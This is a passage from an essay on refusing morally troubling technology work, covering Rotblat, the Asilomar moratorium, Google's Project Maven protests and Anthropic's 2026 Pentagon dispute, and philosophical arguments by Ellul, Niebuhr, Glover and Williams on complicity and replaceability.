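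Probably few would have followed him anyway. Those who stayed most often told him they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the bomb and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

Leaving changed Rotblat's life a great deal. He switched from his line of nuclear physics to the field's medical uses and spent the rest of his academic career at a medical college and hospital. He helped found the British Atomic Scientists Association and organized the Atom Train, a traveling exhibition about the good and evil of nuclear energy. His work with the philosopher Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss nuclear weapons. Holdren notes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat and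 Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the part nuclear arms play in international affairs.

Scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project until the bomb was finished could still campaign against it. Joseph Rotblat, who left in 1944, met old colleagues from the project at Pugwash who shared his worries, so his decision to leave doesn't explain all of his later campaigning. Leaving early may have made him more persuasive, though it is hard to say by how much.

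Rotblat left when his reason for building the bomb disappeared, and he would presumably have stayed if the Germans had kept working on theirs, so his refusal was not quite non-power in Ellul's sense. Forty years later he wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently if the same situation arose.

### A whole field stops for seven months

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally make a dangerous microbe. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces both the fear and the excitement to experiments that two graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, planned, carried out or abandoned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford.

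One laboratory's restraint could not have held the field back for long. Another team soon found an easier way to do such work, as Clason recounts in a profile of Berg, so Berg asked everyone to stop.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg brought together seven scientists at MIT in April 1974, including James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Their open letter, published in the journal *Science* on July 26, asked colleagues to hold off on only the experiments the group considered riskiest, such as those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The pause would last until an international conference had assessed the dangers and scientists had worked out how to contain them.

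Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that the halt was "universally observed" and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Nobody checked that every scientist complied, but the claim is believable because a scientist could not have published a forbidden experiment without revealing that he had broken the moratorium, and an unpublished result would have done little for his career.

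About 150 scientists, as well as lawyers and journalists, attended the conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The scientists agreed on rules for doing most of the experiments safely, with stricter containment where the danger seemed greater. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, adopted guidelines based on these rules soon afterward. Within a year of the letter, scientists had largely replaced the ban with precautions. Within several years, companies were using gene cloning commercially.

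Even this brief halt led to threats of regulation, a public outcry and political grandstanding, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), which also describes Berg as unwilling to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out.

The halt avoided most of the problems described in models of competition. The people asking for it were leaders in the field and were giving up experiments of their own. Everyone waited, so nobody fell behind, and the conference they were waiting for was only a few months away. Afterward, a funding agency could make the new rules a condition of its grants. In 2023, by contrast, most of the people who called for an AI pause did not run the laboratories that would have had to stop, and those laboratories stood to lose a lot of money.

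The Asilomar conference partly conflicts with Ellul's sociology. He thought international commissions mostly demonstrated their own importance, but researchers stopped work to wait for this conference, and it changed what they were allowed to do in their laboratories. It doesn't show people giving up an effective and profitable technique on moral grounds, however, because the scientists postponed the work for safety and then resumed it.

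### Google leaves Project Maven and returns to the Pentagon

In early 2018, Google employees learned that their company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage with AI. Their petition called on Google to cancel the contract and, as Fortune (2018) reported, to adopt a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". More than 3,000 people had signed by April. By mid-May, close to 4,000 had signed, and about a dozen employees were resigning. Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018) describes these as the first known mass resignations at Google over one of its business decisions.

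Google replied with a version of the replacement argument. According to Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration*, the company said it was only providing open-source software, which the military could use without paying Google or asking for its help. If that was true, the employees' resignations would barely have slowed the project.

Google still let the contract lapse when it came up for renewal in 2019. CRN's *Reports* says that Diane Greene, who led Google Cloud, had told employees at a weekly meeting that the company was backing away from the work. Google also published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

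About one person resigned for every 330 who signed, so nearly everyone who put pressure on Google kept their job. No one can tell whether the petition would have succeeded without the dozen who resigned. They may have mattered more than their number suggests, since managers had reason to wonder how many other signatories would follow.

After a year, the protesters had won most of what they asked for from Google, but they had not stopped Maven. The Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, and Palantir, a company that builds data systems for governments, now operates the Maven Smart System. Google's promise lasted a little under seven years, until the company removed it from its public website in February 2025.

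In the spring of 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". When news of the deal leaked, nearly 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the total later reached about 1,000, a quarter of the 2018 figure. This time the company kept the contract. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees why they had lost so much influence.

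One of them, Laura Nolan, had resigned over Maven. She said layoffs had weakened the employees' position and companies now thought AI might replace engineers. She also said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said many colleagues had never heard of the letter or even the deal.

In 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was doing no more than its competitors. It could also point to what had happened to Anthropic, the one leading company that refused.

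### Anthropic refuses two uses

In July 2025 the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Intelligence and defense agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

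Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the company already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The only two uses it refused to permit were lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

The company gave different kinds of reasons for refusing fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, Amodei (2026) said that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no human involved. He had offered to help the department make it more reliable, so this objection might disappear as the technology improved. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible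 with democratic values". The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, so this objection would grow stronger as AI improved.

The department was refusing to sign a promise to observe limits that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Anthropic also had no way to check compliance, because it could not directly see what the department was doing with Claude.

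Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk designation is meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

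A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then issued the designation and told defense contractors not to do business with the company.

Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms it had refused, signing deals for all lawful uses. Nolan lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that agreed to similar terms. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, and Sam Altman later apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Legal experts told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against domestic surveillance. Google's contract states only that the Pentagon "should not" use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and the experts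 did not think this wording was enforceable.

Replacing Claude took about eight months. In September, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's model had therefore been part of the project that Google left in 2018, and others replaced it there too. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, reports for the Korean outlet iNews24 that the department had stopped using Claude by early October. It had planned to finish in August, but Claude was built into too many systems.

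Officials say they lost nothing by switching. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief saw no operational impact. Michael said soldiers using Maven preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Both men have an interest in saying so, but nobody has produced evidence of serious harm to military operations.

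Anthropic helped make the change smooth. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to keep supplying the models "at nominal cost", with help from its engineers, for as long as the handover took. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of two uses and otherwise go on serving the armed forces, not to weaken them, so it deliberately gave up most of the leverage it had from being hard to replace.

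The legal dispute has produced two opposite rulings, because the department relied on two different laws. On August 27 the California court found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had wanted "to make a public example" of it. The judge added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

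On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

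Anthropic lost its defense business because of the refusal, and it told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled contracts. But Legis1 reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without the dispute, but Anthropic's case does show that an AI company can refuse the Pentagon and still grow very fast.

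Anthropic's survival may make refusing look safer to other companies, but the government tried hard to punish it, and so far that seems to have influenced them more. Nolan notes that Google could cite legal and business risks as a reason for accepting the Pentagon's terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief supporting Anthropic, although that is much easier than refusing to work on a military contract.

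It is too early to say whether the refusal prevented anything. In April the Congressional Research Service wrote that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in autonomous weapons. That may have little to do with Anthropic. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and too slow to run on something like a drone.

### Users who deleted ChatGPT

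Users also protested OpenAI's deal. Nolan mentions customer boycotts of ChatGPT, and Legis1 describes a "massive wave" of people uninstalling it. That phrase gives no number, and these reports are much weaker evidence than the signatures and resignations at Google.

Even an exact count of deleted apps would not show how many people gave up generative AI. Suppose a million people delete ChatGPT. If 600,000 install a rival chatbot and another 300,000 come back within three months, only 100,000 have stopped. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude was supporting one AI company against another. People who refuse generative AI altogether, as Greenhalgh does in his own work, are even harder to count, because many never had an app to delete.

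The boycott may still have had some effect, since Altman apologized and promised changes. But OpenAI's own employees were objecting at the same time, and at least one senior employee resigned, so it is hard to know whether he was responding to them or to the boycott. Experts considered the terms of Google's deal weaker, yet it attracted less public attention, and Google's leaders defended it. This contrast is consistent with public anger having influenced OpenAI, though the two companies differ in many other ways.

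### Breadth, duration and replacement

The cases with better records differ in how many people refused, for how long, and whether anyone took their place.

| Case | Who refused | How long | Who did the work instead | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One physicist | For life | His colleagues | His career |
| Recombinant DNA | Nearly everyone in the field | About seven months | Nobody | Safety rules for the whole field |
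| Project Maven | About 4,000 petitioners and a dozen who resigned, then Google | Just under seven years | Other suppliers | Google's weapons policy, until 2025 |
| Pentagon terms | One company | Since February 2026 | OpenAI, xAI and Google | Anthropic's part in military work |

The recombinant DNA halt is the only case in which nobody took over the work. It was also the shortest, and the two facts are probably connected. Getting everyone to stop for seven months is much easier than getting them to stop for seven years, because each person gives up less and has less time to be tempted. Rotblat could refuse for the rest of his life because he needed nobody else's agreement. Four cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that getting everyone to refuse for a long time would take something stronger than goodwill.

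Google's pledge bound a very large company for years, and Nolan says the protest made Google wary of any defense project. But the managers had made the pledge under pressure, and they could withdraw it once the pressure ended. The Asilomar rules were harder to abandon because a funding agency backed them.

Refusals can also make later refusals less effective. Michael said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whether or not it had a dispute with Anthropic, and that it now wanted several. If it gets them, the next company to refuse will leave a much smaller gap. At Google, managers who had lost to a petition in 2018 made it harder to organize another. In both cases the other side learned from the first refusal, and the simple threshold models leave out this kind of learning.

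Signatures are a poor guide to what people will do. The AI workers who signed the July 2026 statement did not promise to stop working. At Google in 2018, there were resignations as well as signatures, and the company could not tell how many more would follow. In 2026, Google seems to have guessed that few employees would resign.

### Refusals that left no record

Unlike most refusals, all these cases were recorded. When a refusal changes nothing, the engineer usually takes another job, her employer hires someone else, and no journalist hears of it. The famous examples therefore make refusal look more effective than it is.

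The error can be very large. Suppose 1,000 people refuse work and ten of them change something by refusing. Historians record eight of those ten and 20 of the 990 who changed nothing. A reader would find that eight of the 28 recorded refusals succeeded, or 29 percent, when the true rate was 1 percent.

The real reason for Rotblat's departure was nearly lost in this way. His file gave a family reason, and people know the real one because he became prominent enough to tell the story. Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would not get the bomb. He is certainly the only well-known one. Another physicist who left that winter for a stated personal reason may have been telling the truth, or may have been told, as Rotblat was, to hide a moral objection.

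Some successful refusals are missing from the record too. After 2018, a Google manager considering a bid for a weapons contract would have remembered the petition and might have dropped the idea before mentioning it to anyone. No employee would then have had to refuse the work, and nobody can count the contracts Google never sought. These gaps make refusal look less effective than it is, so the two errors partly cancel out, but there is no good way to tell which is larger.

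## Is refusal irresponsible?

A refusal can do harm even when the person refusing means well. If a careful engineer resigns and a careless one takes her place, people may end up worse off, and critics can say the one who resigned is partly to blame. Christian writers have made this criticism of believers who renounce force, as have philosophers of people who turn down work that somebody else will then do.

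### Tillich and the tools in the garden

Paul Tillich thought that God created people to make tools. Vandenbroeck explains that Tillich found this idea in Genesis, where Adam uses language to name the animals and technology to look after the garden. In Tillich's view, tools free people from the here and now by letting them pursue goals beyond their bodily needs. He also called technical progress a healing force when it spares people work that ruins their bodies and stunts their minds.

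On this view, someone who refuses may be neglecting a gift. Suppose an engineer could design a better hoist for lifting patients but doesn't, because she distrusts machines. She isn't using an ability that God gave her, and nurses go on hurting their backs.

Ellul reads the same chapters differently. He holds that tools belong to fallen humanity, because people needed something between themselves and the world only after God drove them out of Eden. Technique isn't evil in itself, but it doesn't come from God either, so nobody has a religious duty to develop it.

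Genesis gives both Tillich and Ellul some support. God puts Adam in the garden to till it before anyone has sinned, which favors Tillich, but the first metalworker in the book is Tubal-cain, a descendant of the murderer Cain. The dispute also settles less than it seems to, because people still need tools even if the Fall is the reason they need them. Ellul's reading may excuse the engineer from inventing for its own sake, but she still has a duty to help the nurses.

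Tillich complained that people produce gadgets merely because they can, and that someone who turns trees into planks and human beings into manpower gradually becomes a thing himself. But he thought it hopeless to tell scientists to stop. He looked for a remedy in love for the people nearby and in what he called ultimate concern, meaning whatever a person takes with complete seriousness.

Ellul can answer that he asks each scientist to decide and never proposed telling scientists to stop. Tillich's remark doesn't count against that request. It counts more against campaigners for a pause, but "hopeless" is too strong, since biologists did stop some experiments when Paul Berg and his colleagues asked them to.

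### Niebuhr and the neighbor under attack

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971) made the more serious accusation in his 1940 essay "Why the Christian Church Is Not Pacifist", where he argued that love without power leaves victims to the strong. Crisis Magazine's *Why the Church Is Not Pacifist* (1984) reports that he considered pacifism both "bad theology" and "bad politics", and thought believers in a perfectionist faith could not tell tyranny from freedom.

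A government that turns the other cheek exposes other people to harm, whereas a man who does so accepts the blow himself. In *Christian Faith and the World Crisis*, published ten months before the United States entered the war, Niebuhr (1941) warned Christians not to let religious sensitivity obscure what Nazi tyranny intended to do. He granted that the perfectionists were right about love, but denied that this released them from the duty to defend a civilization.

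According to McKeogh, Niebuhr believed that selfless love means never harming anyone, and he saw guilt even in the reluctant use of minimum force against an aggressor. He thought this standard still applied even though no human action fully meets it. He therefore valued absolute pacifists as witnesses to it, as long as they didn't offer pacifism as a political strategy.

Ellul is close to the kind of pacifist Niebuhr could respect. He insisted that non-power was not a strategy, and both men thought that people who used non-violence to defeat an opponent had misunderstood Jesus. But Ellul could not have accepted the role of witness on Niebuhr's terms, because he believed that every Christian faces the same choice Jesus did, while Niebuhr's witness is protected by soldiers who have made the opposite choice.

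Ellul would answer Niebuhr that people who fight tyranny with its own methods spread those methods. This is partly true of the Second World War, which left the victors with nuclear weapons. But armies also ended the Nazi death camps, and the western Allies didn't become Nazis by winning.

Ellul's own conduct in the Second World War is a better answer to the charge of irresponsibility. Vandenbroeck notes that he openly opposed the Nazis and collaboration, and lost his university teaching post as a result. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, later honored him for helping Jews. Non-power doesn't have to mean standing by, since someone who renounces domination can still hide a family and lie to the police.

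But hiding people could not free France. Ellul concedes that non-power allows an "accidental" act of violence, but this does not cover the Normandy landings, which were planned. Niebuhr has the stronger argument here, since the Gospel episodes Ellul relies on concern Jesus' own safety and not a neighbor's.

Amodei's fear of leaving advanced AI to authoritarian governments has the same form as Niebuhr's argument, but it depends on the builders being able to control what they build. Niebuhr could take that for granted because the Allies knew that their tanks would not turn on them. A government that builds superintelligence to protect its citizens has no such assurance. If nobody can control the system, it endangers the people it was supposed to defend, and Niebuhr's argument no longer justifies building it, because that argument justifies power only where the power protects someone.

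### The duty to help govern

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) asks people to govern AI and doesn't condemn it as such. If AI should be governed, refusing it could be irresponsible in another way. Writing good rules requires people who understand what they are regulating, and if everyone with scruples stays away from AI, the job will fall to people who have none. For example, a radiologist who won't touch AI will probably not be on the hospital committee that chooses a program to read scans, and the committee may never hear her reasons for distrusting the program.

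Ellul agrees with the encyclical more than one might expect. Like the encyclical, he doesn't condemn technique as such. He also wanted conflict, which the radiologist could create by going to the meeting and arguing. But he and the encyclical differ over whether anybody can govern technique. Ellul would ask who is supposed to do it, and he would expect the committee to choose whichever program reads the most scans per hour.

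The pope's request and Ellul's ethic are compatible for most people, because they concern different decisions. The radiologist can support a strict law on medical AI and also decide to keep reading children's scans herself; Ellul would object only to the law. Most Catholics will never sit on a committee that regulates AI, so if they want to do more than vote, they may have to start with what they use themselves.

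### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The secular charge that refusal is irresponsible often begins as an excuse for not refusing. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", published in Polish in the journal *Etyka* as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he didn't.

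Glover points out that a contract killer could say the same. Few people would accept this argument from the killer, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results.

People sometimes say their action makes no difference when it makes a small one. Glover blames this partly on an illusion of size. A donor whose money saves one person from a famine hasn't ended the famine, but has still saved a life. The same illusion can affect judgments about refusal. Suppose a weapon will kill 1,000 people a year, and an engineer's resignation delays it by two weeks. The project's managers will barely notice, but about 38 fewer people will die.

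In other cases, the harm each person does to each victim is too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later they return with troubled consciences, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the harm done by any one bandit, yet the whole village goes hungry again.

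Glover concludes that harms too small to notice still count, as fractions of the total harm they add up to. He calls this the principle of divisibility. Each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of every villager's lost lunch, which adds up to one whole lunch, the same as in the first raid.

This doesn't cover cases with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where most votes change nothing. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem for consequentialists, which is that the result is bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet it seems to make no difference what any one of them does. Considering the average effect of an act sometimes helps. Suppose an AI company builds a new data center for every 100,000 new subscribers, so that only one subscriber in each 100,000 triggers construction. A woman who doesn't know where she comes in the count has a one in 100,000 chance of being that subscriber,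 so on average she is responsible for a hundred-thousandth of the data center.

Neither method helps with the weapons scientist, because somebody else would do his share if he refused. A bandit can work out how many beans he is taking, but that doesn't help him decide what to do if another bandit is waiting outside the village to replace him.

People often respond to the scientist by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Glover doesn't think this works. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he says the question has to include everything that affects the result. If every qualified biologist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, nothing would be any worse. Ignoring what other people will do can lead to dangerous decisions. A country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and be destroyed because the others hadn't. A laboratory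 that paused for the same reason could be making a similar mistake.

Glover finds side effects a more promising argument for refusing. The scientist might do something useful with his time if he refused. His refusal could slightly improve the moral climate among his colleagues, and he could campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and worked as slowly as he could without getting fired, he would have to lie every day, and Glover doubts that people can confine that much lying to one part of their lives. If he came to despise himself, he might also find it harder to behave well in general.

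But Glover admits that side effects won't always defeat the excuse. He describes a scientist who has a large family, little money and hardly any chance of other work, and whom nobody in the field listens to. If the side effects don't outweigh the benefits, Glover thinks the scientist may take the job.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) ends by saying that people should sometimes keep quiet about accepting the excuse, because people who believed that harmless exceptions were allowed would use bad arguments to excuse all sorts of terrible behavior. This is awkward to publish, but it is good advice for anyone who finds the excuse convincing in their own case, particularly if the job pays well.

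### George's job

Bernard Williams had already described someone very like Glover's unlucky scientist in an essay in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. Williams's chemist, George, has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare.

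George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster. The older man wants George partly because this rival's zeal worries him.

By the replacement formula, George's refusal would help the research, because his substitute is better at the job than he is. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, will tell him to accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams says that utilitarians must find this answer obviously right, but he thinks many people would wonder whether it could be right at all.

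Williams thinks utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does" and replaces it with negative responsibility. On that view, if George knows that refusing will lead to a worse result than accepting, he is as responsible for that result as if he had brought it about. Williams objects that this ignores the rival. The rival would do the research only if George refused, but he would be acting on his own plans, and George wouldn't be making him do it.

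Williams also considers side effects but gives them less weight than Glover does. George isn't prominent enough to set an example, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. So both philosophers think side effects may not settle what someone in George's position should do. In that case, Glover would let him take the job, while Williams thinks it would be wrong to say that he should.

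Williams's reason is integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's actions and the convictions his life is about. A utilitarian says the total already includes George's opposition to chemical weapons, as one satisfaction among many, and that it was too small to change the answer. Williams replies that someone with a deep commitment can't treat it that way. If George has to drop his convictions whenever other people's plans change the total, he becomes "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available result.

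Williams allows that integrity can sometimes be outweighed. In his other example, a botanist called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot 20 captives in a South American town. Their captain offers to free 19 if Jim will shoot one, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously right. One difference he mentions is that the people at risk are in front of Jim, whereas the people George's research might kill are elsewhere or in the future.

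The appeal to integrity has a weakness, because bad people have commitments too. A chemist who has devoted his life to making the deadliest possible gas would also lose his integrity if he stopped. Integrity explains why taking the job is so much to ask of George. But to show that he is right to refuse, he needs the reasons that made him oppose the weapons.

### Clean hands

Critics can reply that George is indulging himself. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams states the charge against someone who admits that others will bring the evil about but says that "at least it will not come about through him". Glover makes the same charge against what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that a simple, brave person refuses to take part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. Glover objects that people who follow this principle keep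 their own hands clean in a way that will probably harm others.

He illustrates this with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire. Her one good deed in life was giving a beggar an onion, so God lets her guardian angel hold out an onion to pull her to paradise. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion. The onion breaks and she falls back in.

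In the 1973 essay, Williams answered a version of the charge that calls such people squeamish. A critic who says this is asking George to regard his reluctance as just an unpleasant feeling, which clearly matters less than other people's lives. But George is reluctant because he thinks the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't help him find out whether he is right.

This is a good reply, but Glover shows its limits. People sometimes discover that a strong moral feeling was an overreaction. An atheist who went to church every week as a child may feel guilty about lying in bed on Sunday morning, and he is right to ignore the guilt. George should at least ask whether his own reluctance is a similar overreaction.

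Whether the charge of self-indulgence is fair depends partly on whether George is thinking about people choking on the gas or mainly about what sort of man he would become. In the second case, he has begun to treat his refusal as a way to save himself. Ellul ought to agree, since he counted the wish to justify oneself among the temptations that Jesus resisted. But even if George refused out of pure concern for the victims, he could still speed up the research that kills them.

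Glover also distinguishes judging actions from judging people. If Jim said that he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would think a fine trait of character was influencing him too strongly. If Jim instead cited an article by Bernard Williams and said that he must keep his integrity even though 19 people would die, Glover would think the story about the onion applied to him.

Ellul could accept much of this, because his ethic is more about how a person lives than about single acts. A chemist who never works on weapons may do the wrong thing once in his life, when a worse man will take the job if he refuses. A chemist who decides each case afresh will hear good reasons to accept from many older colleagues, and he will probably end up making weapons, even if his reasoning usually seems sound to him.

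### Complicity

George has another reason to refuse, which doesn't depend on his integrity or on the result. If he took the job, he would be complicit, meaning that he would knowingly contribute to something he believes is wrong. Suppose a gang of bank robbers has three people willing to drive the getaway car. Whoever drives is guilty of taking part, and no court would let him off on the grounds that the other two were available.

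Complicity differs from integrity because it concerns George's relation to the victims rather than to his own convictions. If a soldier died from a gas that George had helped to develop, the soldier's widow could hold it against him. He could tell her, perhaps correctly, that his rival would have finished the gas sooner. She might even accept that, but he would still owe her the explanation. He would not owe her one if he had turned the job down and taught chemistry in a school.

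Complicity comes in degrees, depending on how much someone's work adds to the harm, how closely it is connected to it, and whether they share the aim. The chemist contributes more than the man who cleans the laboratory, and the cleaner more than the baker who sells them both lunch. If even the most remote contribution counted as complicity, nobody could buy or sell anything with a clear conscience. Ellul's sociology makes it hard to say where complicity ends, because if technique is a single system, everyone who uses any part of it helps to keep it going.

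It can also be right to accept some complicity. If George could delay the weapons by ten years from inside the laboratory and save thousands of lives, he should probably take the job and live with the guilt, much as Niebuhr thought Christians should when they fight a just war. But the older chemist can say only that the rival is likely to be more zealous. George would certainly be contributing to the research, and he can only guess how much good he would do by keeping the rival out.

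An engineer is in a similar position if she joins an AI laboratory because she is more careful than whoever else would get the job. She will certainly help to build the model, but she may not make it safer. To keep herself honest, she could write down beforehand what would make her leave, such as the laboratory releasing a model against the advice of its own safety staff. If she left, she would still be complicit in the work she had already done, just as Rotblat's departure ended his contribution to the atomic bomb but didn't undo his earlier work.

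### Giving up a power and withholding a benefit

A man with cancer may refuse chemotherapy, giving up a benefit of his own. Even if a pharmacist shares his doubts about modern medicine, she does something very different when she won't hand over the drugs to a patient who wants them, because she is withholding a benefit from somebody else.

Samuel Florman, an engineer who has written several defenses of technology, ignores this difference when he accuses its critics of lacking compassion. The Gifford Lectures' *Views of Technology* quotes him as saying that people who turned their backs on technological change would be expressing "satisfaction with current world levels of hunger, disease" and privation. Some theologians agree, and see technology as a modern way to obey the biblical command to feed the hungry. Florman's accusation is fair to the pharmacist, but not to someone who gives up her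 own car.

Ellul's ethic doesn't support the pharmacist either. When Jesus refused to turn stones into bread, only he went hungry, and he fed other people when they were hungry. He at first refused a Canaanite woman who begged him to help her daughter, but he then healed the girl. By Ellul's own test, giving the patient the drugs serves life, so the pharmacist has to justify withholding them.

Ellul didn't always keep to this line, since he recommended conscientious objection to vaccination, among other things. A healthy man who declines a measles vaccine gives up his own protection, but he may also infect a baby too young to be vaccinated. Ellul was objecting to state compulsion, which is a serious matter, but the man's reason for refusing doesn't reduce the danger to the baby.

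Ellul could reply that no technique is purely a benefit. The lecture on views of technology gives the example of asbestos. Shipyard workers breathed it in the early 1940s, but their higher death rate became apparent only in the late 1960s. Asbestos also protected ships from fire. A supplier who had refused to sell it would have left sailors less protected but spared many of the workers.

So refusing to provide something can protect people as well as deprive them, and the people protected may not be the ones deprived. The supplier would have had to compare the danger to the sailors with the danger to the workers, and non-power offers no method for doing that. She could at least have asked both groups, who had more right than she did to decide which risks to take.

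It also matters whether someone blocks a benefit or merely declines to create it. A chemist who stops working on a promising drug leaves other chemists free to develop it. The replacement argument then works in her favor. If somebody else will develop the drug, patients lose little when she stops, so her critics can't claim both that her refusal is futile and that it is killing people.

But they can say that refusing causes a delay. If the drug would save 1,000 lives a year, about 38 more people would die in a two-week delay, as many as the engineer saved by delaying the weapon. And if no other chemist could develop the drug, the one who refuses is in nearly the same position as the pharmacist. A rare skill makes it worthwhile to refuse to work on a weapon, but it also makes refusing to work on a medicine very hard to justify.

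Ellul's ethic therefore needs a second principle for cases where a refusal harms people who haven't agreed to it. A reasonable one is that nobody should withhold what another person badly needs unless providing it would do comparable harm. This requires people to consider results, which Ellul didn't want to govern the decision. It also allows non-power in fewer cases than he intended, though the doctors could still leave their timing program switched off, since no patient is worse off without it.

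George falls partly outside that area. He may give up his own salary and prospects, but his children need the money too, and they didn't choose his principles. If he can feed them by teaching or driving a bus, he is free to refuse. If he can't, his refusal deprives them of something they need, and he has to weigh that against what the weapons might do to other people's children.

Voters who support an AI pause may give up very little themselves, since most of the burden falls on other people, such as patients who need new treatments. The danger of AI has to justify making those patients wait, because non-power can't. People who ask the sick to wait also take on some responsibility for them in the meantime. They could begin by asking governments to spend more on ordinary medical research, which could continue throughout a pause.
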